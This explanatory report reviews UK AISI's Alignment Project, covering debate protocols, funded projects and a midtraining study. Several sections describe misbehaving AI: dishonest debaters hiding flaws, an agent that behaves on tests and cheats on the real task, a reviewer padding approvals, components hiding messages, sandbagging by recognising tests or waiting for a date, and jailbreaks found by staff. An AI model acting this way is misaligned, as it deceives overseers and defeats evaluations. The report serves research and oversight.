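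The general 2018 result is that a polynomial-time judge with optimal debaters can decide any problem in PSPACE. "Polynomial-time" means that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. The computation may run for exponentially many steps, but if each round of debate halves the steps in dispute, only one is left after a manageable number of rounds. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than the set of problems the judge could solve alone, although nobody has proved it.

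The result depends on some strong assumptions. The debaters have to play perfectly, and Alice has to know what the memory contains halfway through a computation that might take 40,000 years. The judge has to be right about the small claim at the end. It also has to be possible to narrow the question down to such a claim, which is obvious for a computer program but much less so for a question like whether a new drug policy is wise. Even if honesty is the winning strategy, training has to find it.

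### Flaws that nobody can find

Real AI systems have limited computing power, which matters in debate. In 2020, Beth Barnes found in experiments at OpenAI, with people playing the debaters, that a dishonest player could win with an argument whose flaw was too hard to find. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

In the example with 1,024 steps, suppose Alice's argument contains one false step but neither she nor Bob knows where it is. Even if Bob is certain that the conclusion is wrong, he has to choose a half in every round. If he guesses, he reaches the false step in one of every 1,024 debates on average, and Alice wins the rest. The judge can't reject every argument that nobody has fully checked, because many correct arguments are just as hard to check. Training would therefore reward Alice for making her arguments obscure.

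In 2023, Brown-Cohen and others proposed one solution, a version of debate in which the debater must write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. This works for some problems, but it loses the main advantage of debate. In the programming example, the first system would have to document every piece of its code in advance, in enough detail to answer any criticism.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a version called prover-estimator debate. Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob assigns each a probability instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then has to pick one of the probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and they debate that smaller claim.

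Suppose all 1,024 steps must be true for Alice's argument to hold, and Bob gives each a probability of 99.9 per cent. If the steps are independent, the argument has only a 36 per cent chance of being right, so Bob has in effect rejected it. To beat him, Alice has to find an estimate that is clearly wrong, but she can't because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

This also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win. If all her steps are true, each of Bob's estimates is too low by only a tenth of a percentage point, and she can't win much from such a small error. Her argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't greatly change the probability of the whole. In programming, she could supply many overlapping tests, so that doubt about one hardly matters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an honest Alice with a stable argument can win.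 An honest Bob with computing power comparable to Alice's wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol therefore errs on the side of rejecting good arguments.

The first version of the proof contained an error, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues traced in their July 2026 revision to the definition of stability. Three of the six authors had by then corrected the definition. AISI had asked applicants to the Alignment Project in 2025 whether the original definition was the right one. It was also concerned that the proofs assumed everyone knows which steps of an argument are unstable, which is unrealistic for arguments in ordinary language, and that most long arguments contain at least one unstable step.

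### A better protocol and its limit

Four of the six authors have since published a simpler method in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In this version, after Alice splits her claim, Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose one of the smaller claims to debate.

Their example is a statistical assumption that counts as justified if most published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of catching her by checking a random paper from her two thirds. If Alice instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, a single mistake would reverse the result. Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules let him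 object that her case is too delicate.

Deeper debates save more checking. With 99 papers, 99 pieces of evidence behind each paper and 99 more behind each of those, a full check would cover about 970,000 items. If every layer is as robust as the first, Bob's chance of reaching a false item in a single debate is at least a quarter of a quarter of a quarter, or one in 64. After 300 debates, he has a 99 per cent chance of catching Alice at least once.

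The new method also gives a stronger guarantee. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. In Li and colleagues' version, honesty is each player's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. They expect this to make training more stable, though their paper is theoretical.

Their most interesting result is a proof that no method can do substantially better on the same problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that it can put questions to people but assumes nothing about how they answer. All earlier theoretical work on debate treated human judgement this way. To go further, mathematicians will need to know something about how people judge and where they go wrong, which is a good reason to talk to the cognitive scientists.

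Other recent papers question whether these theorems address the right problem. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI system's advantage over people may come less from computing power than from having learned things that people haven't. For example, a system might predict that a compound is toxic because it has seen millions of laboratory results, and splitting that claim into parts may never lead to something that a judge without the data can check. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debater could follow the rules, tell the truth and still use the transcript to disclose information that it shouldn't.

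### Debates with real judges

When the fund opened, AISI told applicants that researchers had struggled to show any benefit from debates longer than two turns, even with the most advanced models. It also noted that nobody had yet tested prover-estimator debate in practice, and invited proposals to test it with AI systems or people.

The experiments of 2026 are more encouraging, though they mostly test simpler kinds of debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares ways for a weaker model to grade a stronger one during training, and finds that debate helps. It also cites a 2025 study of four oversight games in which debate did best against a stronger opponent, but every method did worse as the gap in ability grew. That is a serious problem for a technique meant to supervise systems much more capable than the judge.

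*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports progress on reward hacking, a common failure in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task properly. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning that uses feedback from an AI system instead of a person.) The paper leaves to future work the "fuzzy" tasks, whose answers can't be checked automatically. Debate would be most useful for those tasks, since it isn't needed where an automatic check exists, such as running a program's tests.

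Whether debate helps also depends on the kind of judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and took account of the judges' prior beliefs so that they got no credit for already knowing the answer. Debate helped the human judges, but the results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent.

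Neither change is strong evidence alone. If debate made no difference, changes at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 23 for GPT-5.2 and one time in 15 for Claude, and the researchers tried several settings, which makes a chance result more likely. But the contrast with the human judges is a concern for anyone who wants to train models through debate, because training takes far more judgements than people could supply, so a developer would need AI judges for most of them.

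### Was theory the right emphasis?

Debate gets so much space partly because AISI's own researchers worked on it, but the wider emphasis on theory was deliberate. Hilton wrote that AISI had focused on areas it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates". In August 2025, Irving invited users of Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, to a meeting in London that October (Irving, 2025, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*). He told them that a core aim of both the meeting and the fund was to bring in more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification, including people new to alignment.

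The Alignment Team estimated that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment without running out of existing problems, most of which didn't depend on one another. OpenAI gave a further reason to support this work when it joined the fund. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company wanted research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working for more powerful systems. AI companies already have strong commercial reasons to run experiments on their own models, but much weaker ones to pay for a theorem that may take years, so a public fund can probably add more by paying for theory.

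The obvious objection is that the theorem may come too late. Debate is a fair test case because it has had more theoretical attention than most alignment methods. Irving and his colleagues proposed it in 2018, Barnes found the main flaw in 2020, and a general remedy appeared in 2025 with an error that was not corrected until 2026. The Alignment Project's grants last two years at most. If very capable systems arrive within a few years, researchers working at this pace may not have settled their definitions by then.

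The theorems may also fail to apply to real neural networks. The team wants what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a system will have some property, such as honesty, if it is trained with enough data, time and computing power, though the proofs don't establish how much is enough. Standard learning theory can show that training will get close to the best solution, but only for problems shaped like a single valley, where going downhill always leads to the bottom. Neural networks have a far more complicated landscape. UK AISI acknowledged a "significant gap" between typical training and the theoretical models of it, and asked researchers to catalogue what theory can't yet explain.

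Even a guarantee that did apply would allow some errors. If it ensured honest answers 99.9 per cent of the time, a system that answered a million questions could still give a thousand dishonest answers. These might do little harm if they occurred at random, but a capable system could choose when to give them, which could make them more dangerous.

The Alignment Team had conceded most of this before the fund opened. In May 2025 it wrote that it was far from being able to build a safety case on such guarantees, and that theory would only be one part of the argument, alongside experiments and tests. But it argued that the alternatives are no better. Experiments on today's models may be weak evidence about future ones, especially if a future model behaves well only when watched. A complete formal proof that a large network is safe is probably out of reach. Researchers can at least use theory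 to identify the assumptions a method depends on, and then test those assumptions with experiments on existing models.

This is a good answer to the objection about neural networks, and the history of debate supports it. The 2018 theorem assumed perfect players, experiments with people showed what went wrong without them, and theorists later worked out which arguments remain safe to use. Neither theory nor experiments would have been enough alone, which also suggests that money for theory needs to come with money for experiments. But the newer protocols have had much more money for theory than for experiments.

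The team had a weaker answer to the objection about time. It expected many people to work on separate problems at once. That does speed up the research, but somebody still has to combine the results and show that together they make a system safe.

AI systems can now contribute to mathematical research, so they might do some of the work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns against relying on this. It argues that AI systems could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if they weren't trying to sabotage anything, because much alignment research has no clear standard of success and human judgement of it is systematically flawed. The forum version, *automated alignment is harder than you think*, adds that these systems would tend to make similar errors, since they would share the same training and many of the same assumptions, so ten studies that all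 supported a system's safety might be little stronger evidence than one.

Theory is less exposed to this danger than most alignment research because a computer can check a formal proof line by line, whoever wrote it. If AI systems become much better at mathematics, the problems on AISI's list that require a proof could be among the first they solve. But a proof checker can't check whether the assumptions hold for a real neural network or human judge, so people would still have to test that by experiment.

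## The 60 projects the Alignment Project funded

According to the UK government, the first 60 Alignment Project grants went to researchers in eight countries, in fields from mathematics to cognitive science. When AISI announced the awards in February 2026, it linked to a full list of recipients and described three of the projects. Universities, research institutes and a Canadian funder have described eight more. These eleven projects are 18 per cent of the total, so conclusions about the whole portfolio are tentative. One paper that acknowledges the programme's support has appeared, and its main finding is discouraging for a popular alignment method.

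### Eleven of the sixty

Four of the eleven are the Canadian awards that Brooks announced for CIFAR. Stanford's department of management science and engineering announced two more in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The Toulouse School of Economics announced another in *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), and ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) announced its own. The last column of the table gives the part of AISI's research agenda that seems closest to each project.

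| Researchers | Country | Field | Subject | Closest agenda area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero | Canada | Computer science | AI that judges sources and checks hypotheses | None in particular |
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | United States | Economics | Incentives, information and memory | Economic theory |
| Alex Smolin, Piotr Dworczak | France, United States | Economics | Misalignment and trust between people and AI | Economic theory |
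| Zhijing Jin | Canada | Computer science | Safety guarantees for groups of AI agents | Economic theory |
| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | United States | Physics | More predictable training | Learning theory |
| Yonatan Kahn | Canada | Physics | Simulated particle data as a test of what AI learns | Learning theory |
| Ben Van Roy | United States | Engineering | How training can produce a dangerously misaligned system | Learning theory |
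| John Duchi, Ramesh Johari, Ben Van Roy | United States | Statistics and engineering | Data needed to capture honest human preferences | Cognitive science, learning theory |
| Linglong Kong | Canada | Statistics | Correcting bad behaviour after release | Post-training |
| Bei Jiang | Canada | Statistics | Estimating the risk of very rare failures | Probabilistic methods |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | Germany | Computer science | Models that can tell when someone is testing them | Benchmarks and evaluation |

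These eleven projects are a poor sample of the 60. Five are Canadian, mainly because CIFAR publicised every grant it paid for. At that rate, 27 of the 60 would be Canadian, which is surely too many for one country out of eight. None of the eleven is led from Britain, but it would be very surprising if a British programme had no British winners, so their absence probably reflects which universities wrote press releases. The eleven also include no companies, although companies could apply.

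The Canadian grants are the only ones of the eleven with a known value, about £90,000 each for the first year. The German grant must be several times larger, since it pays five researchers for two years. If each researcher costs £60,000 to £80,000 a year to employ, salaries alone total £600,000 to £800,000, towards the top of the programme's range.

### Scientist AI

LawZero, whose founder Yoshua Bengio also advises the programme, is building a system called Scientist AI in response to the way ordinary language models learn. These models are trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and they learn to predict a conspiracy theory on a forum in the same way as an article in a medical journal. People online also flatter, bully and deceive each other, and a model that imitates their writing can pick up those habits.

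The first part of the system, which AISI calls "contextualization", keeps track of where a piece of web text came from and how trustworthy it is. If someone on a forum claims that a drug damages the liver, the model should learn that a person made this claim, not that the drug damages the liver.

The origin of a claim matters even more when people copy it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the drug is harmful. A forum post like this one is only slightly more likely to appear if the drug is harmful (60 per cent) than if it isn't (50 per cent), so one post should raise the estimate to about 12 per cent. Ten such posts by people who reached their views independently should raise it to 41 per cent. But if nine of them copied the first, the estimate should stay at about 12 per cent, and a system that doesn't record origins can't distinguish the two cases. A good clinical trial could be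 much stronger evidence than all ten posts. If a trial would detect a harmful drug 80 per cent of the time and wrongly flag a safe one 5 per cent of the time, one positive result should raise the estimate from 10 to 64 per cent.

The second part divides the reasoning between a component that proposes hypotheses and a verifier that checks them. If a patient's liver tests have got worse, the first component might propose that a new drug is the cause and predict that the results should have worsened after the first dose and improved when the patient stopped taking it. The verifier would compare these predictions with the patient's records and estimate how likely the explanation is. The two components communicate in natural language, so a doctor could read the exchange and see where the conclusion came from.

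LawZero also trains the verifier to have as little agency as possible, meaning that it should not pursue goals of its own in the world. A system rewarded for keeping patients on the drug would have an incentive to mislead the doctor, but if the verifier only estimates how likely an explanation is, it has no incentive to favor one answer over another.

This design is sensible but leaves some difficult problems. If training rewards the first component whenever the verifier accepts a hypothesis, that component may learn to be persuasive instead of correct, as a dishonest debater can. The two components could also hide messages in text that looks ordinary to the doctor. And a company could make even a passive verifier part of an agent by writing a simple program that repeatedly asks it which action is most likely to raise profits and carries out each answer.

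AISI wrote that the project "lays essential groundwork for aligning superintelligent systems", which is a lot to claim for a design on the day of the award. It will also be hard to tell what the grant achieved, because LawZero was already developing Scientist AI and even the maximum grant of £1 million would add little to the roughly $30 million from its first donors.

### Incentives, persuasion and memory

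Bergemann, of Yale, and Morris, of MIT, are leading theorists of mechanism design and information design. Mechanism design is the study of rules, such as those of an auction, that lead people with their own interests and private knowledge to a good result. In information design, the rules are fixed and the designer chooses what each person gets to know.

Both are useful when one side knows more than the other, as an AI system often will. Suppose an AI system reviews changes to a company's software, and 30 out of every 100 changes are sound. A manager approves a change if she thinks it is at least 50 per cent likely to be sound. An honest reviewer would recommend only the 30 sound changes. But if training has rewarded the reviewer for approvals, it can get more of them by also recommending 30 faulty changes. Half of its recommendations are then sound, which is just enough for the manager to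 approve all 60. If a faulty change costs as much as a sound one earns, the company gains nothing from having a reviewer.

The manager can do better by announcing that she will ignore the reviewer unless at least 90 per cent of its recommendations turn out to be sound. The reviewer can then include at most three faulty changes with the 30 sound ones. This works only if she can later find out which changes were faulty and the reviewer believes she would carry out her threat.

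Smolin and Dworczak's project, "Designing Human-AI Interactions: Misalignment, Robustness, and Trust", is in the same area of economics. Bergemann and Morris's team studies two narrower questions. The first is how an AI system adapts to its user's preferences over time and what is lost in the process. For example, an assistant that learns its user dislikes bad news may become more pleasant but less useful. The second, which AISI calls "memory design", is what an AI system should remember. A company can easily erase an AI agent's memory of the past week, which it can't do with an employee.

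To see why a company might want to, suppose an agent does ten tasks, of which the first nine are tests and the last is real. The agent gains 10 points if it cheats on the real task, but loses 2 points if it cheats on a test, where the company catches it. An agent that remembers the earlier tasks and knows that the real one comes last will behave on the nine tests and then cheat on the real task.

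If the company wipes the agent's memory before each task, the agent can't tell the ten apart. Cheating then has a one in ten chance of gaining 10 points and a nine in ten chance of losing 2, an average loss of 0.8 points. The agent does better by behaving every time, including on the task that matters.

Wiping an agent's memory makes it worse at its job. Suppose the company earns 5 points from each honest task if the agent remembers its earlier work and 4 points if it doesn't. With memory, the company earns 45 points from nine honest tasks, minus whatever damage the agent does on the tenth. Without memory, it earns 40 points from ten honest tasks. The company should wipe the memory only if cheating would do more than 5 points of damage. The team hopes to find general rules for this trade-off between capability and safety.

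The theory is weakest in assuming, as economists usually do, that the agent has stable aims and calculates how to achieve them. Today's models are less consistent than that. An agent that can save files could also leave notes for itself, and other clues might reveal which tasks are tests. But the theory can be useful without describing today's models perfectly. A developer who knows that a safeguard would fail against a calculating agent has a good reason not to rely on it as models become more capable.

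### Energy Conserving Descent

Silverstein and Ganguli are testing a training method that should make it easier to predict what kind of model a developer will get. Training adjusts a neural network's many values, called parameters, to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how badly the network is doing. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which every point is a different setting of the parameters.

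The standard method, gradient descent, takes repeated steps downhill:

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ<sub>old</sub> − η∇L(θ<sub>old</sub>)

Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η for the size of the step. With one parameter, a loss of θ² and a step size of 0.1, training that starts at 1 moves to 0.8, then to 0.64, and gradually approaches the minimum at zero. When the loss has many minima, the one where training settles depends on where it started and on the details of the steps, and developers can't easily predict which one it will be.

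Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), which G. Bruno De Luca developed with Silverstein, treats training as the motion of an object without friction. The object has a position θ, which is the current setting of the parameters, and a momentum p. A simple rule of this kind keeps the following energy constant:

E = L(θ) |p|²

The loss here is measured from its lowest possible value, so it is zero for a perfect network. Two equations of motion keep E constant:

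dθ/dt = 2L(θ)p  and  dp/dt = −|p|²∇L(θ)

In gradient descent, the slope determines the next step directly, whereas in ECD it changes only the momentum, which then moves the parameters. Their speed is 2√(EL), so they slow down as the loss falls. Where the loss is a hundredth as large, they move at a tenth of the speed and take ten times as long to cover the same distance. They can't get stuck in a poor local minimum because their speed reaches zero only where the loss does.

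Physicists can also calculate where such an object is likely to be. If it moves chaotically enough to explore the whole landscape, the probability of finding it at a particular point is proportional to L<sup>−n/2</sup>, where n is the number of parameters. Low-loss points are more likely, but so are wide valleys, because they contain more points. Doubling a valley's width in every direction raises its probability as much as cutting its loss to a quarter.

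This could matter for alignment because the valleys for an aligned and a misaligned solution may look equally good in training. The programming agent described earlier, for example, could pass its tests by fixing the software or by deleting the tests. If the misaligned valley has the same loss as the aligned one but nine times the volume, nine training runs in ten will end there. A developer who knew this in advance could change the loss or the network before paying for the run. AISI describes the aim as steering training towards complex, aligned solutions and away from simpler, misaligned ones.

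The grant will also pay for tests of a change to the attention blocks of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. In an attention block, the model compares words by multiplying two lists of numbers, called a query and a key. Rotating both lists in the same way doesn't change the result. For example, (3, 4) times (1, 0) gives 3, and after a quarter turn, (−4, 3) times (0, 1) also gives 3. In motion without friction, every such symmetry produces another conserved quantity, much as a planet conserves its angular momentum. These conserved quantities keep the object out of parts of the landscape. The project's title includes "symmetry breaking", so the change probably removes this restriction.

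The equations came before the grant, which pays for testing whether the method works at a meaningful scale and gives developers any practical control. There are good reasons to doubt that it will. The formula describes motion that lasts long enough to explore the whole landscape, while a real training run is short and covers a tiny part of it. Training programs also estimate the loss from small batches of data, and the resulting noise disturbs the energy that is supposed to stay constant. The hardest problem is that a developer would need a way to tell an aligned valley from a misaligned one. ECD might predict that a model will end up in a certain valley 90 per cent of the time without showing how that model would behave in use, for example in a hospital.

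### Rare failures and stubborn ones

Jiang's project addresses the agenda's question about failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests. According to Brooks, statisticians already have standard tools for such events, but researchers seldom use them on language models.

One such tool divides a rare event into more common steps, though Jiang may not use it. Suppose a model gives full instructions for making a poison once in a million conversations. A researcher who wanted to see about 100 failures would need 100 million conversations. Suppose also that one conversation in a hundred reaches the subject of poisons, one in a hundred of those includes part of the method, and one in a hundred of those goes on to the full instructions. The researcher could run 10,000 conversations for each step, starting the second and third sets from points that earlier conversations had reached. Each set would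 produce about 100 successes, and multiplying the three rates would give one in a million after only 30,000 conversations. The margin of error would be roughly 17 per cent instead of 10, which is worth accepting for a test that needs over 3,000 times fewer conversations.

This only works if failures come with warning signs. If a hidden phrase makes the model jump straight from a soup recipe to a poison recipe, there are no intermediate steps to measure, and the estimate will be far too low. Failures that a misaligned system chose deliberately might be like this.

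Once someone has found a failure in a model, the usual remedy is more training. Kong is studying how well this works against behaviour that resists correction. Both Amii and Brooks describe the problem as misalignment that emerges after a model's release, but a model could also learn to deceive during its original training and show it only later.

The number of examples a correction needs affects how quickly developers can fix a problem. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 requests and staff review 200 requests a day, they will find one example every five days on average. A method that needs 50 examples would take about eight months to fix the problem, while one that needs ten would take less than two. Kong plans to find out whether corrective training can be a trustworthy safeguard or whether developers need something more fundamental.

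The German project studies models' ability to recognise tests, which makes both measurement and correction harder. If a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises four tests out of five, testers will measure a rate of 1 per cent. The ELLIS Institute wants to develop ways to counteract this awareness, so that models can't cheat or deliberately underperform in evaluations. It will be difficult to show that an intervention removed only the awareness. If a model misbehaves more often after a researcher alters its internals, the alteration may have revealed the bad behaviour or caused it.

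### A first paper

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest research result with a known link to the programme. Most of the team work at Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit. The team acknowledges support from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, so it isn't clear which parts of the work each funder paid for. Other papers may well acknowledge the programme too.

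Developers can't demonstrate good behaviour for every situation a model will meet. In alignment midtraining, they train the model on many documents that describe the values it should have, after it has learned from ordinary text and before it learns to act as an assistant. They hope these values will guide the model in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

Baines and colleagues tested this with an invented job in which a model chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples of the job in which both motives led to the same choice, so the examples didn't show which motive was right, and tested them on cases where the motives conflicted. The models had up to 110 billion parameters and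 up to a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of midtraining.

At first the method seemed to work. In the largest model, charter documents led to the charter's choice in 90 per cent of cases, and profit documents led to the profitable choice in 92 per cent. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with examples that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model's rate fell to 13 per cent and the profit model's to 46 per cent. The team describe both changes as reversals, but 46 per cent is closer to an even split.

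The 164 examples contained tens of thousands of tokens (the paper gives both 45,000 and 80,000), yet these few clear demonstrations outweighed the descriptions in 190 million tokens of documents. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the other 8,028 examples were compatible with either motive, so every example that could distinguish between the two supported the same one. The result is still bad news for developers, whose real training data is bound to contain some examples that reward the wrong thing.

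In conversation, the models that had changed their behaviour still described the charter's rules correctly, and their stated preference was for rules over profit about as often as in the models that followed the charter. But the price of following the charter now affected their choices much more, and they abandoned it more often as the price rose. Asking a model about its values would therefore have been a very poor way to predict its behaviour.

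The team also tested whether a model would follow rules that appeared in the charter documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. The charter had seven clauses, and the fine-tuning examples covered five. The largest model followed the other two clauses 53 per cent of the time with the charter documents and 19 per cent without the documents. For a smaller model with 27 billion parameters, the rate rose only from 26 to 37 per cent. Both gains shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions.

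The effect also depended on the type of fine-tuning. In an experiment with another model, charter documents increased charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model learned from worked examples, but by only 8 points when it learned by reinforcement without writing out its reasoning. When models did write out their reasoning, they sometimes quoted the charter word for word and still made the profitable choice.

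These results come from invented settings with short, single exchanges. The team used a tenth as much general assistant training as the developers of a comparable open model, and acknowledges that AI companies may do midtraining differently. The experiments show that the method can fail easily, but not how often it fails in commercial models. The team concludes that public evidence is too weak to justify confidence that midtraining solves the central difficulties of alignment.

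Even so, a public funder should want results like this. Anyone who relies on midtraining now knows of several ways to check whether it has worked. The study also provides experimental evidence about what a model learns when its training examples fit more than one pattern, a question from the learning theory part of AISI's agenda. Silverstein and Ganguli are approaching the same question through physics, and Van Roy through a general mathematical model of how training can lead to catastrophic misalignment.

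### How well the awards fit the agenda

Ten of the eleven projects fit at least one area of the agenda fairly well, partly because the agenda was so broad that most serious alignment proposals would have fitted somewhere. Jiang's work on rare failures is better evidence of a match, because it addresses a specific problem that AISI had described. LawZero's project doesn't fit any area well, because it is an attempt to build a new kind of system. AISI had left room for such proposals by accepting anything that addressed its two main questions.

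Debate, the method to which AISI devoted the most space, doesn't appear in the descriptions of the eleven projects. Neither do cryptography, complexity theory or work on the inside of models as a subject in itself. AISI may still have funded these areas. If six of the 60 grants were for debate, a random choice of eleven projects would miss all six about 28 per cent of the time, and these eleven weren't chosen at random.

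AISI seems to have succeeded in attracting people from other fields. Judging by their main disciplines, the two teams of economists and the two led by physicists are the clearest newcomers to alignment, though Ganguli has long studied neural networks. The four projects led by statisticians and engineers come from neighbouring subjects. Jin, LawZero and the German team already worked on AI safety or security. That makes four to eight newcomers among the eleven, depending on whether the statisticians and engineers count. The share across all 60 projects may be lower, because AISI chose its three featured projects to illustrate the portfolio's range, and a university is more likely to publicise an alignment grant to an economist, which is unusual, than one to a safety researcher.

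Newcomers bring methods that the field lacks, but they may also solve a simplified problem that has little to do with real AI systems. Duchi, Johari and Van Roy's project, for example, is on a subject where outside expertise should help. Suppose six users in ten slightly prefer blunt answers and the other four strongly dislike them. A company that records only which answer people choose will conclude that bluntness is popular, even if it makes users unhappier on average. Statisticians have a lot of experience with data that leaves out something important, and they can work out what else the company would need to collect.

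It is too early to judge most of the grants. The awards were announced in February 2026, some teams still had to recruit, and projects can last two years, so the longest will probably continue into 2028. An experimental group that already has its staff and software can produce a paper in seven months, as Baines and colleagues did. A new theorem could easily take longer than the grant, and economists often wait years for a journal to publish their papers. The Canadian projects should be among the first to be assessed, when CIFAR decides in early 2027 which of them to extend.

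## How grants fit with the institute's own testing and research

The AI Security Institute's staff are best placed to test defences that already exist, while most of its grant money goes to research on problems where there is still little to test. Staff and grant-funded work overlap, because the institute also employs theorists and pays some outsiders to test chatbots. Its staff have clearly influenced the research it funds, but influence in the other direction is much harder to show.

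### From attacking defences to inventing them

In May 2026, shortly before he left the institute, Geoffrey Irving described how its work varies across risks, from those already present to those yet to appear. *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026) begins with the misuse of AI to make biological weapons. AI companies agree on the details of this threat and have built safeguards against it, so the institute's staff can try to break those safeguards.

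According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's staff needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. They still found some way to bypass the safety rules of every system they tested.

Experts disagree about how plausible loss of control is and how it would happen. When the institute began its research on AI control, no developer had defences against loss of control in place, so staff had to simulate them before they could attack them. By May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both deployed monitors that check what an AI system has done without making it wait for approval, so staff now have real defences to test.

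Alignment is at the far end of the range. Nobody can test a system far more capable than any that exists, so researchers have to prove theorems, experiment on today's models and look for early signs of trouble. Most of the institute's grant money goes to this kind of work. But a subject can move along the range within about two years, as control did, and staff may later attack a method that a grant holder invents today.

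Irving's range doesn't explain the systemic safety grants very well. One current risk is that doctors stop checking AI-written letters. Staff can't find that risk by attacking a model, because the failure happens in the hospital. The AI Security Institute described its own research on societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, the year it awarded those grants, so the grants bought expertise it was only beginning to build. The societal resilience team's list of risks includes overreliance on AI, markets destabilised by AI agents, and unreliable answers that endanger people's health, and the 20 projects cover all three.

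### Irving's change of mind

Irving accepted his job at the institute in December 2023, after leading safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He thought he was giving up safety research to advise on policy, and in *Why I joined AISI* he called the job "technical work motivated by policy". He felt that most of the research he would have wanted to do belonged inside an AI company, with its computing power and access to the best models.

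In 2026, Irving called this view "a bad take". He still thinks some research is easiest inside a company, such as work that needs reinforcement learning at full scale or complete access to the inner workings of the most capable models, but he had been wrong to treat it as the research that mattered most. People in a company tend to work on what only a company can do. Irving thinks this tendency, along with shared culture and some groupthink, has left companies with a fairly narrow set of safety strategies. He doubts those will be enough, and he doesn't think any single approach to alignment is likely to work.

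The argument depends on whether outsiders can do important work without the access a company has. Baines and colleagues' study of midtraining suggests that they can, but without that access the team couldn't find out how often the method fails in commercial models.

Irving had a personal interest in this conclusion, since he was about to start a non-profit for alignment research. But he had also seen the subject from inside two leading companies, which makes his change of mind more persuasive than the same argument from someone who had never worked at one.

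It doesn't settle whether the government should give grants or hire staff, though. Irving regards the institute as both an independent research organisation and part of the government, so a good alignment researcher working there would also add to the range of strategies.

### What staff and grant holders learn from each other

The AI Security Institute's published research priorities are the best-documented link between its own research and its grants. Staff mainly influence applicants, rather than the other way around. The alignment team's research plans included making sure that systems explore enough during training and finding forms of debate that withstand systematic human error. Both problems later appeared in the Alignment Project's questions for applicants. The institute has also released an early version of ControlArena, its set of simulated workplaces, so outside researchers can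 test safeguards in the same settings as its staff.

The alignment team expected to broaden its own work "in part through collaboration with the research community", but no published change to the institute's priorities is known to have come from a grant.

The second link between the grants and the institute's own work is staff time. Research sponsors advised applicants to the Alignment Project. They may have learned something in return, such as a mathematical tool they didn't know, but the institute hasn't published an example.

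Sponsoring ongoing projects probably takes a modest amount of staff time. If a sponsor spends three hours a month on each project, including a call and some reading, the 60 projects take 180 hours a month, a little more than one full-time job. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's worry about overstretched experts is more serious if the few senior people who have to test new models at short notice also take the calls.

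The third link would be staff using a method, dataset or finding from a grant in model testing. The AI Security Institute has described this only as a possibility, telling Challenge Fund applicants that their research "could be applied to real world model testing". Neither its grants page nor its research agenda gives an example. This is fairly weak evidence that none exists, because the agenda dates from 2025, when the first projects were still under way, and the institute doesn't publish all of its methods.

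AgentHarm shows what such a case would look like, although the institute presents it as its own work and doesn't connect it with any of the three grant programmes. Its published tasks measure whether AI agents refuse to do harmful things, and they showed that leading models were surprisingly compliant with malicious requests, even without a jailbreak. Institute staff now use these tasks to test safeguards before a model's release, along with extra tasks that they keep private. A developer could train a model to refuse the published tasks, but not the private ones.

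Several grants could produce something similar. Staff are concerned about *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately hides what it can or would do during a test, and they planned to build tests for three versions of it:

- The model misbehaves so rarely that a test of ordinary size is unlikely to catch it. Bei Jiang's project on rare failures is about estimating such risks.
- The model misbehaves only when it recognises that it isn't in a test. The German project on test awareness is about this problem.
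- The model waits until a date by which testing should be over. None of the eleven Alignment Project grants described earlier is specifically about this.

Staff could also extend their single-exchange test of criminal misuse by following an imaginary user from curiosity to action, as the Institute for Strategic Dialogue did in its study of extremism.

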